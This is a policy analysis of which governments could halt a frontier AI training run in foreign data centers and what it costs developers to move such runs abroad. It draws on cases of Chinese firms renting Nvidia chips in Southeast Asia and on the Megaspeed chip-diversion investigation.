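The United States could order the cloud company to stop the run because the company is American. The company could comply from its headquarters and would have little reason to refuse, because its executives and most of its assets are in the United States. The order would apply whoever the tenant was, even a Chinese developer. For example, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, that some of Microsoft's and Oracle's new capacity in Malaysia was probably for ByteDance.

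Malaysia could also order the run stopped, because it takes place in Malaysia. The country already requires permits for American AI chips that enter or leave (Wong, *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, July 2025). If Malaysia wanted the run to continue, it could forbid the cloud's local subsidiary to cut off a paying customer. The company would then have to break one of the two countries' laws. Most such companies would probably obey the United States, since they have more to lose there, but Malaysia could fine them or withhold approval for new buildings.

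The United States can also try to stop American companies from building data centers abroad. In November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on those that do, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He did not explain how he would enforce it, and said he had not yet told his officials about the plan.

### An Emirati site with American operators

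The United States and the UAE share control over Stargate UAE, which G42 is developing and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate. The United States could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop a run because they are American companies, and could threaten to withhold Nvidia's chips. The UAE could order a stop because the site is on its territory, or act through G42, which its national security adviser controls.

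If OpenAI were the tenant, a US order to OpenAI and Oracle would probably be enough to stop the run. It might not be enough if the run belonged to the Emirati government or a local company. Oracle could suspend the account and withdraw its engineers, but the Emiratis would still control the building and its power supply. They could try to take over the machines and restart the run. They would need people who could manage a very large cluster, and they could expect no more chips or technical support from American suppliers. But the existing chips might keep working long enough to finish a run of a few months.

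A host country that buys "sovereign" computing may still depend on American companies. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that they often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers instead of removing it.

### A Singapore company with a foreign subsidiary as its tenant

Suppose a Singapore company rents chips in Singapore to the local subsidiary of a foreign AI developer. Singapore could order the subsidiary's run stopped because the data center is on its territory and the operator is a Singapore company. A cap on American cloud providers would not apply. If the subsidiary's ultimate parent were American, the United States could give orders to the parent, but only under a separate rule for developers.

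A Chinese parent or the Singapore operator could refuse an American order, so the United States would have to rely mainly on its control over chip exports. In May, BIS (2026) issued guidance that applies a license requirement for advanced chips to any entity whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or certain other countries. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

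The United States used this kind of pressure on November 24, 2026, when it blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related entities over an alleged risk that they would divert advanced chips. Malaysia's trade ministry then had data center operators notified not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, according to The Straits Times. Malaysia chose to act on the blacklist, so American officials did not need to enter a Malaysian data center. A host country less dependent on American trade and chips might have refused.

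### A Chinese cloud on Chinese chips

The United States would find it hardest to stop a Chinese cloud company running Chinese chips in a third country. China could order the company to stop because it is Chinese, and the host country could do so because the data center is on its territory. The United States would have neither basis for an order, and it would have no authority over the chips unless it could show that its export law covered them because they were made with American technology. It could still argue that the computing run had effects in the United States, but it would have to persuade the host country or China to act, and either could refuse.

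The United States could threaten the host with trade penalties. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the US Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or blacklistings if countries tolerate evasion of its new chip rule. A run that used no American technology would not evade that rule, so the United States would need another justification for the penalties.

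This case was mostly hypothetical in 2024. Richardson and colleagues found Chinese operators in countries such as Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, but almost no AI investment under their control. They warn that they probably underestimate how much computing Chinese companies operate because the data is poor. If the site were in Malaysia, the government might not know about the chips either. Its planned disclosure rules cover only AI processors subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

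### What a colocation operator can see

In all these cases, a government must first find out that the run is happening and who could stop it. The building's operator is easy to find but may be unable to help. A colocation company knows who signed the lease and how much electricity the machines use, but not whose model is on the chips. Its customer may have rented the machines to a cloud seller, which may have sold the time to a reseller, and each company may know only the next one in the chain.

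Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that colocation companies may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Operators had never had to report this information, and in November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry still had no details from them about their customers in China.

The new US rule is meant to make operators find out who uses their compute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that companies may need to change their contracts to learn about their customers' customers. If a data center can't or won't explain how it screens its clients, BIS presumes that a chip supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. But this information concerns links to China and a few other countries, so a government could not use it to learn that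 an American or European developer was exceeding a training cap.

A landlord that received a stop order could cut the power, but this would shut down everything on the same supply, possibly including other customers' machines. Sending the order to the cloud seller or the chip owner would be better, but the chip owner may be unknown too, as at DayOne Nusajaya.

### Data centers at sea and in orbit

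Putting a data center on a ship or a satellite would change which state had territorial authority over it, but not the nationality of its operator or the origin of its chips. On the high seas, a ship is generally subject only to the state whose flag it flies, and owners can often choose a state with few rules. Coastal states have authority over ships within 12 nautical miles of their shores, and over fixed installations used for economic purposes up to 200 nautical miles out. In orbit, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction over a spacecraft to the state that registered it. If a US cap applied to American cloud companies wherever they operated, it would still cover one whose machines were on a Panamanian-flagged ship or a satellite registered in Luxembourg. The ship would also need ports for fuel and repairs, and the satellite would need ground stations, all on some country's territory.

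## What it costs to move a frontier training run abroad

Renting chips abroad, beyond the reach of a training cap, need not cost a developer much more than renting them at home, so for the first year or two the main obstacle is finding enough chips that aren't already booked. Within two to three years, companies can build new sites. The developer then has to weigh the value of a larger model against the risks of training it in another country, such as theft of the model or retaliation by its own government.

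### Using capacity that already exists

In the short run, a developer can train only on foreign chips that are installed and not in use by another customer. Few clusters outside the United States and China are large enough for a frontier run, and customers often book new ones before they open. An analyst at Malaysia's RHB Investment Bank told The Business Times that he expected AI chip orders for sites under construction there to hold up for six to twelve months, because large cloud companies and colocation providers had made firm bookings. Operators seldom publish how much of their capacity is free.

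New restrictions on Chinese customers may free some data center capacity abroad. In November 2026 the United States gave foreign data centers 90 days to obtain licenses if they supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Operators that fail to get licenses will need new tenants in early 2027. Many chips could become available in Johor if ByteDance leases close to the share of capacity there that some sources claim.

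A developer that already rents chips abroad may not need to find idle ones for a training run. It could train on the chips it has and, for a few months, answer its foreign users' queries from American data centers, which a training cap would not forbid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the delay between a user and a distant server is not a significant factor in most uses of AI today. Privacy and data-storage laws would still keep some of the query work abroad, and the freed chips might be scattered over several cloud regions. A developer can split a run across sites, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model, but only with very fast links between them.

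### Building a new site

How soon a developer could train at a new foreign site depends mostly on how fast the host country can supply power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimated the time from project approval to a large data center's first working chips at about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (before any delay from the war), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A 100 MW site then takes roughly another year to reach full capacity. These estimates don't include the time needed to obtain permits and a source of power.

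These are judgments based on a few comparable projects in each country. The Emirati figure rests largely on a projection for Stargate UAE, which has yet to open. Timelines also vary widely between projects. OpenAI had the first 147 MW of its Abilene site in Texas running after 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a smaller data center. The study does not cover Malaysia, but it cites an International Energy Agency figure of under three years for a grid connection there, compared with up to seven in Germany.

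Developers can save a year or more by generating their own electricity, usually with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. This has worked well in the United States, but manufacturers have long waiting lists for large turbines, and on-site power is harder to provide for sites that need gigawatts. Most foreign capacity a developer could use within two years of a cap would therefore have to be under construction already when the cap took effect. A government that announced its cap years in advance would give developers time to build abroad.

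### What a delay costs

The same researchers built a financial model of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. It subtracts a site's costs from its revenues over twelve years, adds the site's value afterwards, and discounts later income by about 6 percent a year. An American site is worth about $10 billion on this measure. The table gives the loss from various changes.

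| Change to the American site | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |

Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the cost of an AI data center, and their prices are similar everywhere, so electricity matters less than one might expect. Land and construction labor are cheaper in some countries, but they are too small a part of the total for the savings to make up for a long wait. India has much lower construction costs than the United States and still ranks below it.

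In the basic version of the model, the United States ranks second to the UAE. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, also behind Finland, India and Canada. The differences between the leading countries are small. The Emirati site is worth only 3.5 percent more than the American one, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that their general trends are more reliable than any specific figure. They also assume that a site earns the same revenue in every country.

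GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds that total costs are similar in the United States and the UAE, with cheaper energy but more expensive construction in the United States. The comparison leaves out the time needed to connect a very large site to the grid. If the finding is right, inherently lower costs do not explain why American companies are going to the Gulf. GovAI suggests subsidies, business opportunities and hedging against delays at home as possible reasons.

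### Why a training cap is different

A training cap would cost a data center's owner less than a construction delay does, because an unfinished site earns nothing, while a finished one can still answer users' queries, run smaller training jobs and rent chips to ordinary businesses. If other customers rented all the chips, the owner might lose nothing.

If other customers did not buy the computing capacity freed by a cap, the owner could lose more than it would from a delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5 percent more revenue would raise a site's value by about 8.5 percent, because most of its costs stay the same. If a fall in revenue lowers value in the same proportion, a site that lost 5 percent of its revenue because of a cap would lose about $850 million in value. A cap would therefore give owners a strong reason to build abroad only if demand for other kinds of computing were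 weak. Demand was not weak in late 2025, and one Wall Street analyst told the researchers that anyone with power for their chips would find customers, "whatever the power costs."

The fall from second to fifth place shows how a delay would affect the owner of a building, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a cap. Under a cap, the loss falls mainly on the developer, who has to do without a larger model. The computing power of the largest sites has been growing more than threefold a year, so a developer that didn't expand its computing power for that long would fall far behind any rival that kept up.

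How much this matters depends on whether rivals have to wait too. If the cap binds every leading developer, each loses less by obeying it. But the first to train abroad would then gain the most, and the others would have a reason to follow.

### A run on 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer wants to train abroad for 90 days on 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the type that Humain ordered for Saudi Arabia. Using 16-bit numbers, each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly two and a half times as many as an H100. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but this assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, which is rarely the case in training. At 40 percent utilization, the total is:

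100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶

That is almost eight times the usual 10²⁶ threshold. If utilization were only 30 percent, the run would reach 5.8 × 10²⁶. With 8-bit numbers the chips run about twice as fast, so the total could be around 1.6 × 10²⁷.

Developers seldom publish how much computation they use. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The run in the example is about one and a half times as large, but the biggest runs of late 2026 may be much larger. At the same utilization, Colossus 2 in Memphis could perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ to 4.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, four to six times as many as the example run.

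At most a handful of sites abroad could handle this run today. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia could finish it in about 39 days if one customer had all the chips and a fast network connected them. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be about the right size once it opens. A developer that only needed to pass 10²⁶ operations would have a much wider choice of sites. For example, the 18,000 chips in Humain's first order could pass that threshold in about 64 days.

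### The price of moving it

Phillips-Robins and colleagues take $10 an hour as the typical price of renting one GB200, the GB300's slightly older predecessor. The run needs 216 million chip-hours, so at that price it would cost about $2.2 billion. A GB300 may cost more, although a customer this large would probably get a discount.

The developer would pay most of the $2.2 billion rent at home too, so the cost of moving is only the difference. When the researchers compared cloud prices for chips of the H100's generation, most of the countries in their model were within 10 percent of each other, and South Korea was 23 percent higher. A 10 percent difference would add about $220 million to the rent, and 23 percent would add about $500 million. But the comparison used prices for answering queries, and a customer that suddenly wanted 100,000 chips in one place might pay far more. If the developer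 had to offer double the normal rent to displace another tenant, moving would cost an extra $2.2 billion.

A company that wanted its own site would have to invest more upfront. A cluster of this size would cost about $7.7 billion to build, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per unit of computing at Nusajaya. But the owner would have the site for years and could rent it out between training runs.

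The developer also has to get the chips. Qualifying American companies are exempt from the new license requirement for countries such as Malaysia, but others might have to wait for a license. By the Carnegie estimates, a three-month delay costs $178 million for every 100 MW, and this cluster would need more than 200 MW.

Moving the data is easier. Copying 100 terabytes of text over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes a little over two hours. Video could be a problem, since a collection a thousand times larger would take about three months, but the developer could start copying early or ship the data on drives.

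Few of the developer's employees would have to go abroad for a rented run, because they can control it remotely. But a new site needs electrical engineers and construction managers to be there in person, and they are harder to recruit near a war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some developers in the Middle East have changed their in-person work rules because of the danger.

### Risks that are harder to price

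The developer's most valuable property is the model itself, and anyone who copied its weights, the internal values that training produces, could run it without paying to train it. The weights are on the foreign machines throughout the run, even if the developer later takes them home and deletes the copies abroad. Brookings lists theft of weights, sabotage and covert access among the risks of overseas sites, and expects their severity to depend partly on whether an American or a foreign company operates the data center. A developer trying to avoid a cap on American cloud companies would have to use foreign-owned clouds, over which American courts and officials have the least power if someone steals the model.

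The host country's laws are another source of risk. A government may be able to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that copyright law could make frontier training difficult in some countries. A developer that rents for 90 days can at least leave when the run is over, but one that has built a site would find leaving expensive. Brookings warns that host governments could use this dependence as leverage in a dispute.

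In the Gulf, the developer would also have to consider the risk of attack, since Iran has struck Amazon's data centers there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war would affect the value of a site. In their milder scenario, construction takes six months longer and insurance costs 0.5 percent of the investment each year, which makes an Emirati site worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. In a longer war, with a one-year delay and insurance at 1 percent, the gap grows to 7.8 percent, or about $780 million for each 100 MW.

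Even the second scenario may be too optimistic about insurance. The researchers cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf had risen to $5 million for every $100 million insured, five times the rate they assume. At that price, full cover for the $7.7 billion site would cost almost $390 million. Insurers had also reduced the amount they would cover.

A developer that openly avoided a newly imposed cap, even legally, would probably antagonize its own government, and the largest American developers depend on Washington for export licenses and contracts. President Trump's threat to tax American companies that build data centers abroad shows that such hostility is possible even without a cap. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump also said his administration would not allow a proposed data center in Finland to proceed.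 IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that the power to tax belongs to Congress. The tax threat concerned construction, and it is unclear whether it would affect a company that only rented chips abroad.

No one can reliably estimate the cost of a stolen model or an angry government. Leaving those costs aside, spending an extra $500 million to move is worthwhile if the developer expects the larger model to bring in more than that in additional profit during the year it would otherwise have waited. If the developer has to pay double rent, the threshold rises to $2.2 billion. A new 100 MW data center earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so $2.2 billion is about eleven months' revenue from one such site. A leading developer could well expect a new model to be worth that much.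 The extra rent alone would probably not stop it from moving abroad, although a serious risk of losing the weights might.

### Do American limits already push building abroad?

Growing American opposition to data centers offers some evidence of how companies react to limits at home. In July 2026 New York became the first state to halt new large data centers, meaning those that use 50 MW or more. The governor's office expects the moratorium to last up to a year, but the order sets no such limit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). That September, the governors of Connecticut, New Hampshire and Oregon paused or refused data center projects within a single week, according to a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The great data center backlash threatens to disrupt the future*.

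By November 20, voters had backed data center restrictions in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited by IBTimes UK. About three-quarters of midterm voters said they opposed a new data center in their own community (WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*).

Local bans have had little effect on construction so far. In October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW, equal to about 6 percent of the 38 GW due to open in 2027. The November elections may change this. In *Data center diaspora*, Sunnucks cites a Goldman Sachs analysis estimating that moratoriums could delay up to 45 percent of planned American data centers. The figures are compatible because the first counts delays before the elections and the second is an upper estimate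 of future delays.

A blocked project doesn't necessarily go abroad. The data center company Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's moratorium would probably push investment out of the state, but did not predict that the money would leave the country (*New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, expects data centers to move to states with friendlier rules (Higgins, *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). Holger Mueller of Constellation Research also mentioned other states first, though he thought some sites might end up in Canada or Mexico (IT Brew, *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation*).

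There are also signs of a move overseas, but they are weaker than they look. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data center plan for Malaysia the day after the elections. An investment of that size takes more than a day to prepare, so the election result can't have caused it, although Alphabet may have expected the result. Sunnucks also reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, describes looking for data centers around the world to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States.

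Malaysian analysts at Kenanga expect their country to gain from American restrictions, but their forecast is about companies "planning to offshore", and they did not identify a project that had moved because of the restrictions. Malaysian builders were already doing well. The Business Times puts the value of data center construction contracts there in 2026 at a record $4.4 billion.

This evidence is only partly relevant to a training cap. A company that cannot build in New York can try Texas, but a developer that wanted to exceed a national cap would have to go abroad. On the other hand, a moratorium prevents a company from having a data center at all, while a cap would still let it use one for almost everything else. Moratoriums could therefore lead companies to build foreign sites for ordinary commercial reasons, and the companies could move training runs there if a cap were imposed later.

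### What ties developers to the United States

The leading developers have most of their computing power in the United States, along with their investors and largest customers. Arnold Platz, who heads a Hungarian technology recycling company, told Sunnucks that the industry's move abroad was "diversification, not an exodus", because the capital, chips and customers were American. He has an interest in the matter, since he was also recommending Hungary and Poland as places to build, but the Carnegie figures partly support him. The United States builds almost as fast as the UAE, and large cloud companies can pay for much of the construction from their own profits.

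Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, notes that numerous jurisdictions around the world already have moratoriums on building data centers. A developer leaving the United States may therefore face local opposition elsewhere too, though probably not in the Gulf, where governments can overrule it and are eager to invest. Brookings notes that Emirati and Saudi state funds have invested in AI infrastructure, so American developers can also find capital there.

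Proximity to customers matters less for training, which Brookings considers far less dependent on location than answering queries. Stanislav Kazanov of the software company Innowise told Sunnucks that he expects systems serving Americans to stay near them, but thinks training data centers are more likely to go abroad, possibly to Malaysia, India, Canada or Mexico.

A developer could avoid a cap by moving abroad only the few training runs that exceed it. Those runs may also be a shrinking part of its computing. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that answering queries will use more energy than training from 2027. Epoch AI and the research group EPRI think the trend is unclear, because higher demand could lead developers to train larger models. If McKinsey is right, a developer could keep most of its chips, staff and customers in the United States and still do its largest training runs elsewhere.

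## What moved abroad after earlier restrictions

After the United States stopped selling its best AI chips to China, some of the largest Chinese developers began training models on the same chips in Southeast Asia. This is the closest precedent for a training cap that pushes work abroad. After Singapore paused new data centers and China banned bitcoin mining, much of the activity also reappeared in other countries within a few years. But no developer in these cases was escaping its own government's limit on a single very large computation, so we can't use them to estimate what share of frontier training would move.

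### How Chinese developers came to rent abroad

The United States has blocked sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022. The rules applied mainly to shipments, so a company in Malaysia or Indonesia could lawfully buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer over the internet. Nvidia made weaker, compliant chips for the Chinese market, but the US government restricted one of them, the H20, in April 2025.

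People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that training abroad has grown steadily since then. TechSpot, summarizing their account, adds that a Biden administration rule would have treated such rentals as export violations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in 2025, before its full restrictions took effect. Renting abroad therefore remained lawful until a new US rule restricted it in November 2026.

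Chinese companies have reasons besides American restrictions to train AI models abroad, so some of this training might have moved anyway. President Trump eventually allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, but Beijing blocked imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* reports that demand for training capacity is growing faster than China can build it.

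### Alibaba and ByteDance

The Financial Times named Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies that train their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The companies sign long leases or usage agreements with non-Chinese firms, which own the chips and keep legal control of them. The newspaper's sources said only parts of the large training runs took place offshore, and the published accounts give neither the number of chips nor the percentage of training done offshore.

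Some work stays in China. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and continued to train at home. Chinese companies also increasingly use domestic chips to answer users' queries. Because China restricts the export of personal data, companies adapting models for Chinese clients have to do so inside the country, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*.

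Business records give a better idea of the possible scale. Reuters reviewed internal documents from Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the United States later blacklisted. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* reports that one entry showed a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, for 615 computing systems, and that another showed a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both entries amended an existing agreement for computing services, so Apex would have been renting computing power rather than buying chips.

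Both entries work out to about $3.45 million per system, close to the price of a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. If all 1,055 systems were such racks, they would hold about 76,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run at a single site. But the agreements also covered projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, so the chips may have been intended for several sites. The documents don't show who used the computing power or whether any Chinese company had remote access to it.

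ByteDance's plan for 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, through the cloud company Aolani, is about half as large. Only these two known arrangements come near the size of a frontier training run.

### INF Tech and the engineers with hard drives

The Wall Street Journal traced the chips in a smaller rental from the factory to the customer. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The California company Aivres sold the chips, in 32 racks, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.

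Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that a Jakarta company operates the chips and INF Tech only rents them, an arrangement that lawyers consider completely legal. PC Gamer describes the same chips as having made their way to China. The dispute is mostly about policy. Critics worry that companies on the US blacklist could use the same route.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each carrying a suitcase with 15 hard drives of data for training an AI model. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, which would be about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. The engineers planned to take the finished model home.

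The engineers carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet would have taken too long or attracted attention. The company first signed its lease through a Singapore subsidiary, then set up a Malaysian company when the data center asked for a local customer. This shows how a subsidiary can hide a tenant's ultimate parent. None of this was smuggling, since no chips entered China.

### Moonshot AI

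In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand, probably for training. He did not say how many. Moonshot did not comment at the time, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026).

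Infobae also summarizes a CNBC report that Moonshot had tried to rent Blackwell chips in Europe. One anonymous source said the talks involved clusters of 8,000 chips or more. Two said Moonshot wanted the chips mainly to answer users' queries, while a third knew of some interest in training. No source said the talks led to a contract. Under one proposal, Moonshot would have paid 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because the cloud companies and their lenders feared the United States might ban such rentals.

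Bloomberg found firmer evidence in documents filed with Beijing regulators. In August 2026 Moonshot signed contracts worth 432 million yuan to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The value per server was roughly 350 percent above the going rate in the United States, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. It is unclear where the servers are. A markup that large would be surprising in a country where the operator could buy the servers freely, but it doesn't prove they are in China.

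The table shows how many operations each arrangement could perform in 90 days at 40 percent utilization, assuming all its chips are in one place and on one fast network.

| Customer | Chips | Form of access | Operations in 90 days | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's subsidiary Apex | About 76,000, if each system is a 72-chip rack | Computing-service agreement with Megaspeed | 5.9 × 10²⁶ | Delivery, location and users |
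| ByteDance | 36,000 planned | Cloud service from Aolani in Malaysia | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | How many chips are running, and for what |
| Moonshot AI, in Europe | 8,000 or more | Talks about renting | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | No confirmed contract |
| INF Tech | About 2,300 | Rental from Indosat in Jakarta | 0.2 × 10²⁶ | How INF Tech uses them |
| Unnamed developer in Malaysia | About 2,400, at eight per server | Rental of 300 servers | 0.1 × 10²⁶, if they are H100s | Developer and chip model |
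| Moonshot AI, August contracts | 256, at eight per server | Rental of 32 servers | 0.02 × 10²⁶ | Location of the servers |

Only the two largest cases involved enough compute to pass 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and no training run of that size has been publicly confirmed in either. The other cases show that renting compute abroad was easy to arrange, but they are poor evidence that a frontier training run could move abroad.

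### The Megaspeed case

Renting out chips in Malaysia was lawful, but US investigators suspect that Megaspeed sent chips on to China without the required US license. The company denies this, and authorities have not publicly established that it broke the law.

Megaspeed was previously called 7Road International and had ties to Chinese state-backed investors, according to *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026). It took its current name in March 2023, around when Alice Huang became its managing director. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, and that the company became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

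Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases vary widely. In October 2025 the New York Times reported roughly $2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to estimate $4.6 billion and about 136,000 Nvidia units by November 2025, more than half of them Blackwell chips, as Thairath Online reports. The internal documents that Reuters saw list $13.3 billion in contracts for 2024 and 2025. Contracts may include orders that suppliers never delivered, so the customs figure better indicates how many chips Megaspeed received.

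The suspicion of smuggling is based largely on chips that investigators and journalists couldn't find. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* summarizes Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. Chips in storage or at sites in other countries could explain part of the gap.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month American agents inspected the company in Singapore and interviewed Huang, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement, issued on November 17, 2026, announced no charges against Megaspeed.

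Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025 into whether companies had made false declarations when they bought servers. Suppliers had shipped the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether anyone had then sent them elsewhere. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complains that the American server maker Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that US authorities gave little help in obtaining it.

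In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offense related to the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role in the company, and barred her from returning. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. The ministry says it learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the June 2025 inspection.

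Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked, but no AI chips, according to an anonymous official quoted in The Straits Times (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and much of it then to China, possibly by private jet. Shipping records show that the subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100 chips, between 2024 and 2026 (NDTV, *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit*, 2026). The records confirm the first part of the official's account, but not that the hardware went on to China.

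Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix. It was checking with customs officials whether the companies had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

The US attorney general said that investigators in the Megaspeed case had not reached a conclusion (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

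On the day he returned (November 23 in Washington, November 24 in Singapore), the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies, including Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Apex, on its trade blacklist. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the department will review any license application with a presumption of denial. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that the listing omitted a designation needed to cover chips made in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate worldwide rule already covers the advanced ones.

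Bain Capital's data center unit had already removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. After the blacklisting, another landlord, DayOne, cut ties with Speedmatrix (Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026)).

Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The company has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary Apex "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The same article describes a 2024 loan from Apex to Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. The loan shows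 close financial ties between the companies, but it is equally consistent with renting and with smuggling.

### Chips that reached China

There is better evidence in other cases that restricted chips physically reached China. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data center was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had the necessary permits and that the customer had agreed not to resell the rack to restricted destinations. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that financing documents linked the rack to a site associated with Alice Huang, but Gigabyte did not name the Malaysian buyer.

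The total value of diverted shipments is unknown. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 worth about $13.4 million and said this was almost certainly an undercount. US prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. Singapore has charged four people and four companies with offenses including fraud over server purchases.

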